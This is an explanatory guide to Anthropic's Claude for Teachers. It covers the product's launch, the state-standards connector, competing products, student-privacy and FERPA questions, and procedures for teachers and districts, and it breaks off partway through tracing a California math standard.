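# Claude for Teachers: how Anthropic's assistant writes lesson plans matched to US school standards

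## What Claude for Teachers is and why Anthropic launched it

Claude for Teachers is a free version of Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, for people who work in US primary and secondary schools. Its main use is drafting lesson plans. A teacher gives a grade, a subject and a topic, and Claude looks up what the state expects students in that grade to learn, then writes a plan and the worksheets to go with it. Anthropic launched the service on July 14, 2026.

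Any adult on the staff of a US K-12 school (kindergarten through twelfth grade, roughly ages 5 to 18) can have an account after proving that they work there. Students cannot have one. The account is free through July 30, 2028. Under the current terms on Anthropic's help page, *Claude for Teachers*, it includes the features of Claude Pro, the company's paid personal plan. Usage is still limited over each five-hour period and each week, at a level Anthropic considers enough for everyday classroom work.

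### Standards, curricula and the Common Core

The United States has no national curriculum. Each state publishes its own academic standards, which are official statements of what students should know or be able to do in a subject by a given grade. Standards are short. For example, under one mathematics standard, fifth graders (age 10 or 11) should be able to add and subtract fractions with unlike denominators. The standard doesn't specify how many days to spend on this, what to teach before it, or whether to start with pictures or a rule. Those details are set by the curriculum, which is the ordered lessons and materials a school uses to teach the standards. School districts, the local bodies that run public schools, usually choose the curriculum, often from a commercial publisher. Two schools in the same state can therefore teach the same standards from different books and in a different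 order.

The fractions standard comes from the Common Core, a shared set of mathematics and English standards that associations of state governors and state education chiefs published in 2010. More than 40 states adopted it. After a political backlash, mostly from conservatives, some states withdrew or rewrote their versions, often keeping much of the content under a new name. A mathematics lesson written for one state will therefore often, but not always, suit another.

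Suppose a fifth-grade class is about to learn to add 1/2 and 1/3. In the first week of its curriculum, students fold and compare paper strips until they notice that halves and thirds both divide into sixths. They don't learn the written rule until the second week. On day two, the teacher asks an AI assistant for a lesson on the standard. The lesson it writes opens with the rule of multiplying the top and bottom of each fraction by the other's denominator, so that 1/2 + 1/3 becomes 3/6 + 2/6, or 5/6. This lesson is standards-aligned, because the mathematics is right and it teaches exactly what the standard requires. But it isn't curriculum-aligned, because it tells students the result they were going to spend the week working out.

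Drew Bent, who leads Anthropic's education work, has described two kinds of complaint from teachers about earlier AI tools. In Chalkbeat's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Teachers* (2026), he recalls hearing that AI lesson plans were often detached from the content teachers had to cover. In Langreo's *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers. Why Some Critics Are Concerned* (2026), he describes one complaint about the standards teachers are held to and another about relevance to what they were actually teaching. The second problem is harder to solve because a state's standards are public and the same for all its schools, while an outside company can't know which lesson a class has reached unless someone tells it.

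### How the product came about

Claude was linked to state standards ten months before Claude for Teachers launched. On September 23, 2025, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released an early version of Knowledge Graph, a database that connects standards to the smaller skills within them and the order in which students usually learn them. At the same time, it connected the database to Claude and renamed its education work Learning Commons. Sandra Liu Huang, who runs that work, wrote in Learning Commons' *Scaling proven learning practices* (2025) that many educators already used Claude for lesson plans and problem sets, and that the link would make Claude's answers more specific.

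Anthropic's additions in July 2026 were mostly packaging around that link, but they were useful: a paid-level account at no charge, contract terms written for schools, instructions for Claude on how to build a lesson, and access to two published curricula. Learning Commons co-wrote the first two sets of instructions, one for planning a lesson and one for adapting it to students at different levels.

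Anthropic first offered Claude for Teachers directly to individual teachers. Mark Racine, a former technology leader in Boston's public schools, told Langreo that he welcomed the competition but faulted Anthropic for skipping the district leaders who vet such tools. Bent replied that a district version was coming, and Anthropic released it on August 28. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* (2026), an administrator accepts the terms once for the whole organization, then adds and removes staff and sets policies. Teachers who had already signed up with a school email address move into the managed account. Anthropic also added two more sets of instructions that day. One helps a teacher rehearse the key moments of an upcoming lesson, and the other has Claude write short checks of what students have understood, at first only in mathematics.

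On November 10, the American Federation of Teachers, one of the two large national teachers' unions, and its New York branch announced that Anthropic had signed a legally binding agreement on privacy and safety. According to Modan (2026), in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*, the company may use student and educator information only for authorized educational purposes, and the terms also apply to its existing agreements with districts. Three days later, Anthropic extended the free period to July 30, 2028 for both individual teachers and districts, the latest change in its own list of updates. It had originally offered at least one free year to anyone who signed up before June 30, 2027.

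### The parts of the product

Claude is a large language model, a program that produces text in response to written requests. Claude for Teachers uses the same model that Anthropic offers its other customers, with four additions.

Claude queries Knowledge Graph through the connector, which also brings in lessons from Illustrative Mathematics and OpenSciEd, widely used curricula in mathematics and science. Each skill is a folder of written guidance, reference files and scripts that Claude loads for one kind of task. The nine partner tools available at launch let teachers use other companies' services from inside a conversation. For example, ASSISTments supplies automatically scored mathematics problems, and Eedi writes diagnostic questions meant to reveal how a student is thinking. Claude for Teachers also includes Claude Code and Cowork, agent tools that carry out multi-step jobs without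 a prompt at each step. Anthropic gives the example of a task that runs at four o'clock every school day, reads that day's exit tickets (short questions that students answer at the end of a lesson) with names and other identifying details removed, and adjusts the next day's plan.

The connector's value is disputed. Dylan Kane, who teaches middle-school mathematics in Leadville, Colorado, told Langreo that knowing the standards matters far less than knowing how they build on last year's and how to break a large one into manageable pieces. In his experience, general-purpose models already do that kind of thinking well with a good prompt, but produce mediocre work when asked for a generic lesson attached to a standard. Huang responds that without the database a model "is guessing on those connections versus knowing." She bases this on internal research by Learning Commons and Anthropic, the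 two organizations with the strongest interest in that finding.

Kane had not tried the product when he said this, and the database does contain much of what he asks for, namely the smaller skills and their order. But the order in which standards build on one another is different from the order of lessons in a particular school's books. Claude could have a perfect map of what comes before and after adding fractions and still not know that the fractions class is using paper strips until Friday. If a class uses neither Illustrative Mathematics nor OpenSciEd, the teacher has to supply its curriculum, though Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude for Teachers* offers the connector's open curricula as a reference for Claude's drafts.

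### The competing products

Anthropic entered the market later than specialist companies such as MagicSchool and Brisk Teaching, which had been offering generative AI tools for teachers for a couple of years by July 2026, as Langreo notes. These two rivals are now also partners, and their products are among the nine tools that a teacher can use from Claude. Brisk's tool includes standards-aligned lessons, which overlap with what Claude for Teachers does on its own.

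Google had an advantage because schools already used Google Classroom, its software for setting and collecting schoolwork. In 2024 it piloted lesson planning there with Gemini, its AI model. The following year, Google announced in *Gemini in Classroom* that it was making more than 30 AI tools free to every educator with a Google school account. A teacher could enter a grade and a topic and get a first draft of a lesson plan. The same post announced a link to standards, but for tracking student performance rather than planning lessons. Teachers would tag assignments with a standard and then follow how students performed against it. By 2026 Google was running a pilot with standards from the UK, Australia, Canada, Japan, Brazil and Mexico, giving it a wider reach than Anthropic's US-only product.

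Google's tools also serve students, which has become awkward. Google (2026) opened Gemini in Classroom to students of all ages in August. By November it was planning to switch AI off in school students' accounts unless an administrator turns it on. McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, reports that the change is due next year and that schools that keep AI off will also lose Google Search. Google had not set a date, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google To Turn Off its AI Tools For School Children By Default* (2026). Anthropic avoids this dispute because it has no student accounts.

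The closest match to Claude for Teachers is ChatGPT for Teachers, which OpenAI launched on November 19, 2025, eight months before Anthropic's product. *A free version of ChatGPT built for teachers* (2025) describes a workspace with unlimited messages, file uploads, image generation, links to Google Drive and Microsoft 365, and shared projects for teachers who plan together. The product launched with district controls and a first group of districts that employ nearly 150,000 people. The announcement lists no database of state standards. In one of its sample prompts, the teacher instead attaches a curriculum and asks which of a set of technology standards apply to it.

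OpenAI has kept growing since. By August 26, 2026, it was working with more than 100 school organizations in 30 states, with a combined total of over 300,000 educators and staff, according to *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more U.S. school districts* (2026). It offered a plugin for planning lessons and adapting materials, and a privacy agreement that districts in 16 states could adopt without negotiating their own. Between January 1 and July 16, OpenAI counted about 800,000 messages from teachers about lesson planning and 900,000 about report cards and progress reports. Anthropic's pitch centers on lesson plans, but paperwork seems to be at least as large a part of what teachers want help with.

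Microsoft has a K-12 version of its Copilot assistant and a program for teachers, Microsoft Elevate for Educators, which EdSurge's *Anthropic Introduces Claude for Teachers* (2026) counted among the competition on launch day. In September 2026, Microsoft became the first large AI developer to sign the teachers' unions' binding privacy standard, about two months before Anthropic did. Education Week (2026) reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are also partners with one of the unions in a five-year, $23 million academy that trains teachers to use AI.

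### The dispute over motive

Anthropic says it launched Claude for Teachers because teachers are short of time. The company argues that research supports practices such as small-group instruction and adapting lessons to students at different levels, but that few teachers can manage them for a full class every day. Bent told Chalkbeat that a teacher with 30 students cannot fit in everything the evidence supports. Asked about money, he told Langreo, "Our education team doesn't have revenue goals; we are focused on impact."

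Benjamin Riley, the founder of the think tank Cognitive Resonance and a persistent critic of AI in schools, does not understand why Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers. His essay *Why is Claude for Teachers?* contrasts Anthropic with OpenAI and Google, which followed the usual technology strategy of attracting individual users first and charging them later. A product that gets teachers and children into the habit of using it fits that strategy. Anthropic, however, had succeeded by selling to businesses and had stayed out of schools, where Riley thinks there is very little money to be made. It then entered the school market just as parents and districts were turning against classroom technology. Riley wonders whether Anthropic wants data, since the launch material encouraged teachers to upload student rosters and attendance records.

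He also criticizes the product. After trying the ready-made lesson prompt, he told Langreo that there was "really no differentiator" from what OpenAI and Google offer. In the essay, he describes asking for a lesson on the civil rights movement and getting what he considers the bland structure that all these tools produce, which only an expert teacher could rescue. He considers the 50-state database pointless, because a teacher needs only one state's standards, and politically reckless after the fight over the Common Core, which he describes as an Obama administration project.

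Some of these objections are weaker than they sound. State officials sponsored the Common Core, though the Obama administration encouraged states to adopt it, partly with grant money. Knowledge Graph collects the states' existing standards and does not require any state to change them. A company that wants to serve teachers in both Ohio and Oregon needs both states' standards, even though a teacher in Ohio has no use for Oregon's. The theory that Anthropic wants the data for training conflicts with its terms, which rule out training its models on teachers' conversations, and, since November, with its agreement with the unions.

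Riley's claim that Claude for Teachers lacks a differentiator is stronger than his brief test could show. Learning Commons offers Knowledge Graph to any developer, and it has published the first two teaching skills for use with any language model. Anthropic presents this openness as a public good, and it may well be one, but it also leaves OpenAI and Google free to adopt the parts that most distinguish Claude for Teachers from ChatGPT or Gemini.

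Bent's remark about revenue goals covers his own team, so the company may still hope to gain from teachers who grow used to Claude, the strategy Riley attributes to its rivals. At launch, Anthropic pointed districts that wanted central control toward a discounted paid plan. Six weeks later it gave them that control for free, with charges for extra usage only if an administrator opts in. Anthropic seems to be keeping up with a competitor rather than hurrying to earn money from schools. By late August, OpenAI had moved the end of its own free period from June 2027 to June 2028, and Anthropic's new end date is a month after OpenAI's. Bent said in July that he hoped to keep the product free beyond its first year, and the extension does that. OpenAI says it may adjust its price once its free period ends.

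## Choosing an account and deciding what student information to enter

A school employee can sign up for Claude for Teachers individually or join an organization that the district manages. Both options include the same teaching tools and usage allowance, but they differ in who accepts Anthropic's contract and who controls the account. These differences matter most when a teacher wants to enter information about a student.

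### Who can have an account

Anthropic's launch guide opened the program to any staff member aged 18 or over at a US K-12 school or district, including aides and administrators. Its current help page has a narrower list: classroom teachers, coaches, specialists, interventionists, librarians, counselors and "other certificated staff," meaning employees who hold a state license for their work. Three school lawyers, Maher, Smith and Zittoun (2026), already gave the narrower list in *Anthropic Launches Free “Claude for Teachers” AI Tool* ten days after the launch, so the mismatch looks like loose wording rather than a change of policy. An aide without a license can reasonably apply but may not be approved.

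People who work with schools but not for one have a harder time getting an account. In *Claude for Teachers Is Free for a Year, but I Have Questions*, Reimers describes a failed application. Reimers directs professional development at TCEA, a Texas educators' association, and works with teachers across the state, but Anthropic couldn't confirm a connection to a particular school.

Students of any age can't have a Claude for Teachers account. A student over 18 who uses Claude does so under Anthropic's ordinary consumer terms. Teachers outside the United States are also ineligible. The launch guide said this was the case "at this time," and it hasn't changed.

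### Signing up alone

A teacher signs in to Claude with a school email address, selects "Get verified" and uploads a document that shows their job, such as a school ID, contract, pay stub or teaching certificate. An outside company, Goodstack, checks the document, usually within a day but sometimes in up to three. The teacher can keep using Claude in the meantime, but Anthropic's K-12 terms apply only once the check is complete. Until the confirmation email arrives, a teacher shouldn't put any school records into the account. Anthropic asks teachers to verify again from time to time.

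Some educators object to handing over these documents. Joe Phillips, a school district technology leader, points out in *Anthropic Launched Claude for Teachers. We Blocked It for Our District* that districts already know who their employees are and run login systems that could confirm it. He doesn't see why teachers should send pay stubs and identity cards to one more company, even a careful one. Reimers advises teachers to find out who receives the documents, how long they keep them and when they delete them. The district route mostly solves this problem, because only the administrator who applies has to upload a document, and teachers use their normal district login.

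### Joining through a district

For the district route, Anthropic's *Set up Claude for Teachers for your school or district* says that an administrator with the authority to set up technology for the school or district first accepts the K-12 terms, a data processing agreement and an addendum for public schools on behalf of the whole staff. Goodstack then confirms the administrator's affiliation. Next, the district proves that it owns its email domain by adding a short record to the domain's settings. Finally, it connects single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for all their software.

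The district opens a 30-day window in which every existing Claude account on its email domain has to move. Each teacher can bring over what the system allows, start fresh or do nothing. If a teacher does nothing, Anthropic closes the account at the deadline and deletes it along with its data. Some material can't be moved, so teachers should export their work first. A new organization starts with a limit of 500 seats, and a district that needs more has to request them before it opens the window.

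Administrators choose which connectors their teachers can use, and all are off by default. Anthropic mentions no exception for the Learning Commons connector, so if a district overlooks this setting, Claude might not be able to look up state standards for its teachers.

| | Individual account | District organization |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the terms | The teacher | An authorized administrator, once for all staff |
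| Who controls features | The teacher, within the plan | Administrators, who choose the features, models and connectors |
| Who can read chats at the school | Only the teacher | The teacher and, if the district turns on the tool for it, the organization's primary owner |
| Usage limits | Five-hour and weekly limits | The same limits for each member |
| What is off | Member management, roles, single sign-on, seat purchases | Connectors and charges for extra usage, until an administrator turns them on |
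| Identifiable student information | Only with authorization from the school or district | Only as district policy allows |

A teacher in a district organization should treat Claude like a work email account. The organization's primary owner can use the Compliance API to see and delete what any member has written or uploaded. An individual account gives a teacher more privacy from the employer, but public-records law may still apply to it. Maher and colleagues warn Connecticut districts that teachers' use of Claude raises questions under the state's Freedom of Information Act and record-retention rules.

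### The school-official exception in FERPA

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, or FERPA, is the US federal law on the disclosure of student records. A school generally needs a parent's consent before it gives an outsider personally identifiable information from those records. Asking every family about every piece of software would be impractical, so schools often rely on an exception that lets them treat an outside company as a "school official." The U.S. Department of Education, in *Who is a “school official” under FERPA?*, lists four conditions for this:

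1. The company performs a service for which the school would otherwise use its own employees. Planning lessons and reviewing student work fit this description. However, the school has to be the one outsourcing the work. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) refers to services that an "agency or institution" has outsourced, which doesn't describe a teacher signing up alone.
2. The school has direct control over how the company uses and maintains the records. A district organization gives administrators tools for this. With an individual account, the school may not even know that the account exists.
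3. The company uses the information only for the purpose for which the school disclosed it, and follows the law's limits on passing it to others.
4. The company meets the criteria in the notice of FERPA rights that the school publishes each year.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* gives the reason for the exception, which is that the company must be acting for the school, not just selling it something.

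Anthropic can promise to limit its own use of student records, but it can't put itself under a school's control or add itself to a school's annual notice. Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, similarly told Langreo in July that an education company can't declare itself FERPA-compliant because the law governs school districts, not companies. The district has to tell the company which exception it is using, or whether it needs parents' consent. Teachers can very rarely give that consent themselves. Anthropic now describes the product as "FERPA-configured," which is more accurate, although a busy teacher could easily take it to mean that the legal question is settled.

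### What the K-12 terms require of a teacher

Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* require the customer to guarantee that they have the authority under FERPA to name Anthropic a school official, and to agree not to enter student data without that authority. With an individual account, the teacher is the customer and makes both commitments.

The more sensible reading of the clause is that a teacher who lacks the authority can still use Claude to plan lessons, as long as no student data goes in. The second half of the clause would be unnecessary if every customer had the authority, and Anthropic's current advice to teachers fits this reading. Read literally, though, the first half is a guarantee that most teachers can't truthfully give. Uploading a class roster without the district's permission breaks the agreement, however well Anthropic protects the file.

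The financial terms favor Anthropic over a teacher with a free account. If a parent sues Anthropic over a student record that the teacher uploaded, the teacher has agreed to defend the company and pay any judgment, except to the extent that Anthropic itself broke the law or the contract. Most other claims between the two sides are capped at $100 or the last year's fees, whichever is greater, so the cap for a free account is $100. The cap doesn't apply to the teacher's duty to cover claims against Anthropic.

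Public districts get better terms than individual teachers. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026) places the contract under the law of the district's own state and removes the duty to cover claims where state law forbids a public body to accept it. The addendum doesn't apply to individual accounts, so a public-school teacher who signs up alone may take on a liability that the district could not legally accept. Anthropic would gain little from pursuing a teacher for money, and may never do so.

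The data protections are fairly strong. Anthropic acts as a processor, so it handles personal data only to provide the service and on the customer's instructions. It must report a security breach within 48 hours and delete the customer's data within 30 days after the agreement ends, with exceptions for legal requirements, disputes and the prevention of harmful use. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Data Processing Agreement* (2026) included both deadlines at launch. The company has since added an explicit ban on using student data for advertising or marketing, a ban on building student profiles unless the customer asks for them, and a promise to delete data on request while the agreement is in effect.

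Anthropic accepts no responsibility for third-party features, such as the partner tools that teachers can use within a conversation. A district that has approved Claude for student records still has to review each partner that might receive them.

### How Anthropic corrected its launch examples

In its July 14 announcement, Anthropic encouraged teachers to upload rosters, diagnostic results, attendance records and their own notes so that Claude could build a picture of the class. Phillips also found a reference to notes from IEP meetings, where a school plans the education of a student with a disability. Farther down the page, Anthropic said the product was for individual educators and a district version was coming soon. Phillips worried mainly that teachers could disclose protected records without authorization while believing they were using the product as intended.

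On July 21, a week after the launch, Anthropic added a note that district and state policies determine whether and how teachers may use educational data in Claude. It kept the examples, so the page still showed teachers doing something many of them had no authority to do. Three days later, Maher and colleagues pointed out the problem to Connecticut districts.

On August 28, the day it launched the district version, Anthropic corrected its examples so that the folder a teacher gives Claude contains "de-identified diagnostics, exit tickets, and notes." Anthropic explained in a dated correction on the same page that using identifiable student information requires authorization from the school or district. On its help page, Anthropic now tells individual account holders without this authorization not to include any identifiable student information.

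The advice is now clear and the correction is public, but the correction took more than six weeks, while many teachers were preparing for the new school year. Teachers who signed up in July and never went back to the announcement may still be following the old examples.

### Why some districts objected

Phillips's district blocked Claude, even though he considers it one of the best AI models available. When student data goes into an unapproved application, the district responds as it would to a data breach. The teacher may have saved an hour, but staff then have to find out who opened accounts, which students' records were entered, whether those included special-education or behavior files, and whether the company can prove it deleted them. Anthropic's promise not to train on conversations doesn't satisfy Phillips, because he first wants to know whether the data should have left the district.

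Mark Racine, the former Boston schools technology leader, had a similar complaint. He told Langreo that districts were trying to get teachers to think twice before uploading data to outside tools, while Anthropic was encouraging the opposite in its launch material. He also thought that claims of FERPA compliance sounded like marketing. Drew Bent, Anthropic's education lead, replied that teachers should always follow their district's policies.

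The district version answers much of the criticism. Anthropic made the management controls free, whereas Phillips had predicted a familiar sales strategy of giving teachers free accounts and then charging districts for the controls needed to manage them. Districts can also now hold the contract themselves, which was the main demand of Leonie Haimson, co-chair of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy. She argued in Straight Arrow's *Big tech pitches AI for teacher burnout. Educators call it a Band-Aid* that a district can't control student data when only the teacher has an agreement with the company.

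Anthropic still offers individual accounts, including to teachers whose districts have never reviewed Claude. A district can take control of those accounts or close them by claiming its email domain, but it must first accept Anthropic's terms. A district that doesn't want Claude at all has to rely on staff rules and on blocking the service on its network, which won't stop a teacher from using it at home.

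Cassie Creswell, also of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, argues that removing names does not make student data safe. She told Straight Arrow that "it takes so little information to re-identify" someone, and that it is unfair to make teachers responsible for catching every detail that could identify a student. Her objection is worth testing because Anthropic's advice to individual teachers now depends on de-identification.

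### An example: exit tickets with the names removed

Suppose the fifth-grade class from the earlier example has spent a week adding fractions. On Thursday, the 26 students complete an exit ticket that asks them to work out 1/2 + 1/3 and write a short story problem to match. The teacher, who has an individual account and no authorization from the district, cuts off the names, numbers the tickets and prepares to upload them so that Claude can sort the mistakes.

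On ticket 17, a student wrote, "My pump gave me 1/2 unit at snack and 1/3 unit at recess. How much insulin did I get?" The student answered 2/5 by adding the top numbers and the bottom numbers, a mistake the teacher wants to know about. But only one child in the grade wears an insulin pump, so anyone at the school who saw the ticket would know whose it was and that the child got the answer wrong.

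Anthropic's agreement defines de-identified data as data that "cannot reasonably be linked, directly or indirectly, to a particular person." Ticket 17 doesn't meet this definition, though the other 25 tickets may well. The account makes the student easier to identify, because it uses a school email address and setup asks what the teacher teaches and where. Anthropic promises not to try to re-identify de-identified data, but that promise doesn't cover ticket 17, because it was identifiable from the start.

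Several harmless-looking details can also identify a student when combined. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, gives the example of a teacher who uploads information about a reading program for students with a type of dyslexia. A student's essay about a family fight on vacation in Maine shows signs of the same disability. Another teacher then asks for help with a supportive letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce after a trip to Maine. Together, these could reveal the student's identity, the disability and the divorce. Sparks notes that no research has tested this with student data, but that in other studies AI models often re-identified people by cross-referencing background facts and writing styles.

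In the fractions example, Claude can help with Friday's lesson without seeing the tickets. The teacher only needs to say that 17 students wrote 5/6, six wrote 2/5 and three left the question blank. If the teacher also wants help with the story problems, they can replace the insulin pump with a recipe that uses 1/2 cup of milk and 1/3 cup of water, without changing the student's mistake. The teacher should type out the problem instead of uploading a photograph, since handwriting can also identify a child.

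A count of right and wrong answers in a class of 26 identifies no one, so Creswell went too far when she told Straight Arrow that de-identified data is "kind of not really a thing." But she is right about the burden, because the teacher has to read every exit ticket before Claude does, which uses up some of the time Claude was supposed to save. The same applies when Claude reviews the tickets automatically each day, as Anthropic suggests.

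### What the teachers' unions' standard adds

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) released its privacy standard in September through the National Academy for AI Instruction, the teacher-training academy it founded with three AI companies. Microsoft signed that month. Sparks reported that Anthropic was still negotiating then, and Modan reported that it signed an agreement with the unions in November. AFT president Randi Weingarten told Fortune (2026) in September that she ultimately wanted such safeguards in law, and called the Microsoft agreement a first step.

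The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) defines student data to include the prompts a student types, behavioral patterns, device identifiers and anything an AI tool retains about the student. Companies may not train AI models on this data or on teachers' own material, even after removing names, with a narrow exception for safety features. De-identified technical data about how the product runs is also exempt from some of the limits, but companies still can't use it to train generative models.

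Anthropic's own terms already ruled out training on teachers' conversations, and on some points they are stricter than the standard. For example, they give Anthropic 48 hours to report a breach, while the standard allows 72. The standard mainly adds enforcement. It requires companies to have independent security certifications, and the academy or the union can publicly remove a company that fails to fix a serious breach. A district that adds the protections to its contract can enforce them, seek damages, and cancel the contract if the company doesn't fix a serious breach.

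A district's remedies depend on its own contract and other applicable law, so Anthropic's $100 cap on damages may still apply unless the district negotiates it away. The September text covers only products that schools use "under an agreement between the educational entity and the AI Provider," which seems to exclude teachers who sign up on their own.

Districts may also have to ask for the protections. K-12 Dive reports that Microsoft's customers can add them to existing contracts without renegotiating. A district that uses Claude should get a written answer from Anthropic about which protections its contract includes.

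The standard also affects how teachers should use Claude. The academy will teach educators not to let AI grade work without human review, make disciplinary decisions or placement decisions such as ability grouping, or assess anyone's emotional state. A teacher can ask Claude which mistakes appeared in a set of exit tickets, but should personally decide which students to group together.

### What the New York and Los Angeles restrictions mean for staff

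In September 2026, the two largest US school districts restricted the use of AI, mainly by students rather than teachers. Headlines described both measures as AI bans.

New York City announced a one-year pause on generative AI for students through eighth grade. The pause affects about 600,000 children, or two-thirds of the system's students, according to Gould (2026) in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*. High school students may use it in limited ways. Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons, translate and write messages, according to Hidalgo (2026) in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*. They may not use it to grade, to decide whether a student moves up or graduates, or to counsel a student in crisis.

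But teachers who are allowed to plan lessons with AI may still be barred from using a particular product. Hidalgo also lists Claude and ChatGPT among the services the city blocks at every grade level. It isn't clear how far this block affects staff accounts. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that, eight days before classes began, officials were disabling AI features in 38 programs but hadn't said which ones.

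New York's spring guidance also requires any AI tool that handles student data to first pass a ten-step review, and staff can look up approved tools in an online portal, according to News 12. The guidance encouraged teachers to brainstorm lessons and draft materials with AI, provided that a person reviewed the results. A New York teacher should check the portal before signing up for Claude, even for work that involves no student data.

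The Los Angeles school district installed software that blocks all generative AI tools on students' laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). The ban lasts for the 2026-27 school year while the district reviews its AI policies (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*). A block on student devices doesn't stop teachers from planning lessons on staff computers, but the review could lead to new rules for staff.

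Claude for Teachers is easier to fit within these restrictions than products with student accounts, because students can complete a printed worksheet that Claude drafted without using a chatbot themselves. Partner tools need more care because some create interactive activities for students. An activity with its own AI tutor or chatbot could fall under a student ban even if the teacher set it up from an approved account.

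Michael Mulgrew, the president of New York City's teachers' union, told Sparks that he supports the city's pause and wants teachers with AI training to examine the products before the city considers lifting it.

### A decision procedure for teachers

1. Find out whether the district has a Claude organization. If it does, join through the district login and ask what its policy allows, since membership alone isn't permission to enter student records.
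2. If it doesn't, check the district's list of approved tools or ask the technology office. If the district has blocked Claude or prohibits it, don't use a personal device to get around the rule.
3. If the district permits an individual account, sign up with a school email address and wait for confirmation that the K-12 terms apply.
4. Before entering any material, ask whether it describes a particular student. A standard, a textbook lesson or a blank worksheet doesn't.
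5. If it does, and the district hasn't authorized that specific use, replace it with counts or invented examples. Read whatever remains for rare details, such as a medical device or a family event, and leave out anything doubtful.
6. Before sending material to a partner tool, check that the district has approved that tool too.

### A decision procedure for districts

1. Decide whether staff may use Claude for planning, and separately whether they may enter identifiable student information. A district can allow the first and forbid the second.
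2. If it will allow student information, identify the FERPA exception it is relying on, check that its annual notice covers outside companies, and review state privacy law, which may be stricter.
3. Have an authorized administrator accept the terms. Ask Anthropic to state in writing which protections from the unions' standard, if any, the contract includes, and have a lawyer look at the limit on damages.
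4. Request enough seats, and tell teachers to export their work before the 30-day migration begins.
5. Turn on the Learning Commons connector if teachers will use Claude to plan lessons, and review each partner tool before enabling it.
6. Tell staff who can read their chats, how long the district will keep them, and what they may enter, with an example such as ticket 17.

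## How Claude finds the standard and the curriculum behind it

Claude doesn't need any information about students to find a standard. It sends Knowledge Graph a state, a subject and a code or a few keywords, and gets back text that Learning Commons has stored. Learning Commons says the database doesn't receive, view or store any student information.

### How the Knowledge Graph is built

Knowledge Graph consists of entries and the links between them. An entry can be a standard, a learning component, a lesson or a misconception, among other things. Each link has a type, which tells a program how two entries are related. Four types matter most for lesson planning:

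- A learning component *supports* a standard, meaning that it is one of the smaller skills or concepts a student needs to meet it.
- A standard *builds towards* a later one. In the example in Learning Commons' *Math Coherence Map*, a grade 3 standard on what multiplication means builds towards a grade 4 standard on multiplying larger numbers.
- A lesson *teaches* a standard. Learning Commons' *Core concepts* gives the example of a lesson that points to 3.NF.A.1, the grade 3 standard that introduces fractions.
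- A state standard *aligns* with a Common Core standard, with a score for how much the two overlap.

The state standards come from Common Good Learning Tools, and Learning Commons imports its updates monthly. The order of the mathematics standards comes from the Coherence Map, a chart of the Common Core by the nonprofit Student Achievement Partners. The mathematics lessons come from Illustrative Mathematics.

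### Why a lookup differs from recall

Without the connector, Claude has to write out a standard from memory of its training. It will often get a widely copied text like the Common Core right, but it has no record to check the wording against, and a mistake looks just like a correct answer. It could attach one state's code to another state's wording, or quote a version that the state has since replaced.

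With the connector, Claude retrieves the stored wording and an identifier for that entry. Claude can use the identifier to follow the links. According to Learning Commons, Claude retrieves both before it writes any of the lesson.

A lookup can still go wrong, because Claude can look up the wrong state and the database can contain errors. Learning Commons' *Release notes* (2026) list many corrections. In March, for example, Learning Commons reversed links between parts of the Illustrative Mathematics curriculum that had pointed the wrong way. In September it fixed science and social studies standards from three states that were in English but labeled as Spanish. Correcting a database error once fixes it for every teacher, which isn't possible when a model recalls a standard incorrectly in a single conversation.

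### The six queries

Learning Commons documents six queries that an AI model can make:

| Query | What Claude sends | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Standard text | A code, the start of a code, or keywords, plus a state and subject if needed | Up to 25 standards with their wording, grade and identifier, and any more specific standards under them |
| Learning components | The standard's identifier | The smaller skills and concepts within the standard |
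| Earlier or later standards | The identifier and a direction, backward or forward | Related standards, each marked as an exact or partial match |
| Curriculum lessons | A standard's identifier, a position such as "Grade 6, Unit 1, Lesson 19," or words from a lesson title | Up to 150 lessons for a standard, or 25 for a position or title, with the standards each one covers |
| Lesson materials | The lesson's identifier | Teacher notes, sample student responses, a script for the closing discussion, and the order of lessons in the unit |
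| Misconceptions | A mathematics standard's identifier | Common misunderstandings, or a publisher's notes on how to respond to student thinking |

Most requests start with the first query, which supplies the identifier the others need, so its settings can affect everything that follows. If Claude doesn't name a state, the search covers the Common Core and other multi-state standards. A keyword search finds any standard that contains at least one of the words, so a search for "interpret" and "remainder" also finds standards about interpreting graphs or poems. The limit of 25 results may then cut off the standard the teacher wanted.

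Not every Claude user has all six queries. Anthropic lists a public version of the connector for its other customers, and its *Learning Commons* page names only the first three. Learning Commons added the other three to its general server some time after September 22, according to its *Release notes*. Claude for Teachers probably had them earlier, since Learning Commons' account of the launch already described plans that drew on published lessons and misconceptions. The lesson materials query works only for organizations with access to Illustrative Mathematics' teaching materials, which aren't part of the open data.

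### Tracing a grade 4 mathematics standard

California's standard 4.OA.A.3 is part of grade 4 operations and algebraic thinking. Students solve multistep word problems, including some where they must interpret a remainder. They also write equations with a letter for the unknown number and use estimation to check whether an answer is reasonable.

For example, 26 students and 4 adults are going to a museum in vans that seat 7 passengers. Students add to get 30, then divide by 7 to get 4 with a remainder of 2. Depending on the question, the answer could be 5 (the vans needed), 4 (the full vans), or 2 (the people in the last van).

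Learning Commons uses this standard in its sample request, which asks about the skills involved and unfinished learning (earlier material that students haven't yet mastered). The steps below show how Claude could respond to a teacher who asks for the same information and a lesson. They follow the documented queries, with sample contents that fit the standard.

1. **Standard text.** Claude sends the code 4.OA.A.3 and the state, California. It gets back the full wording, the grade, the subject and the identifier.
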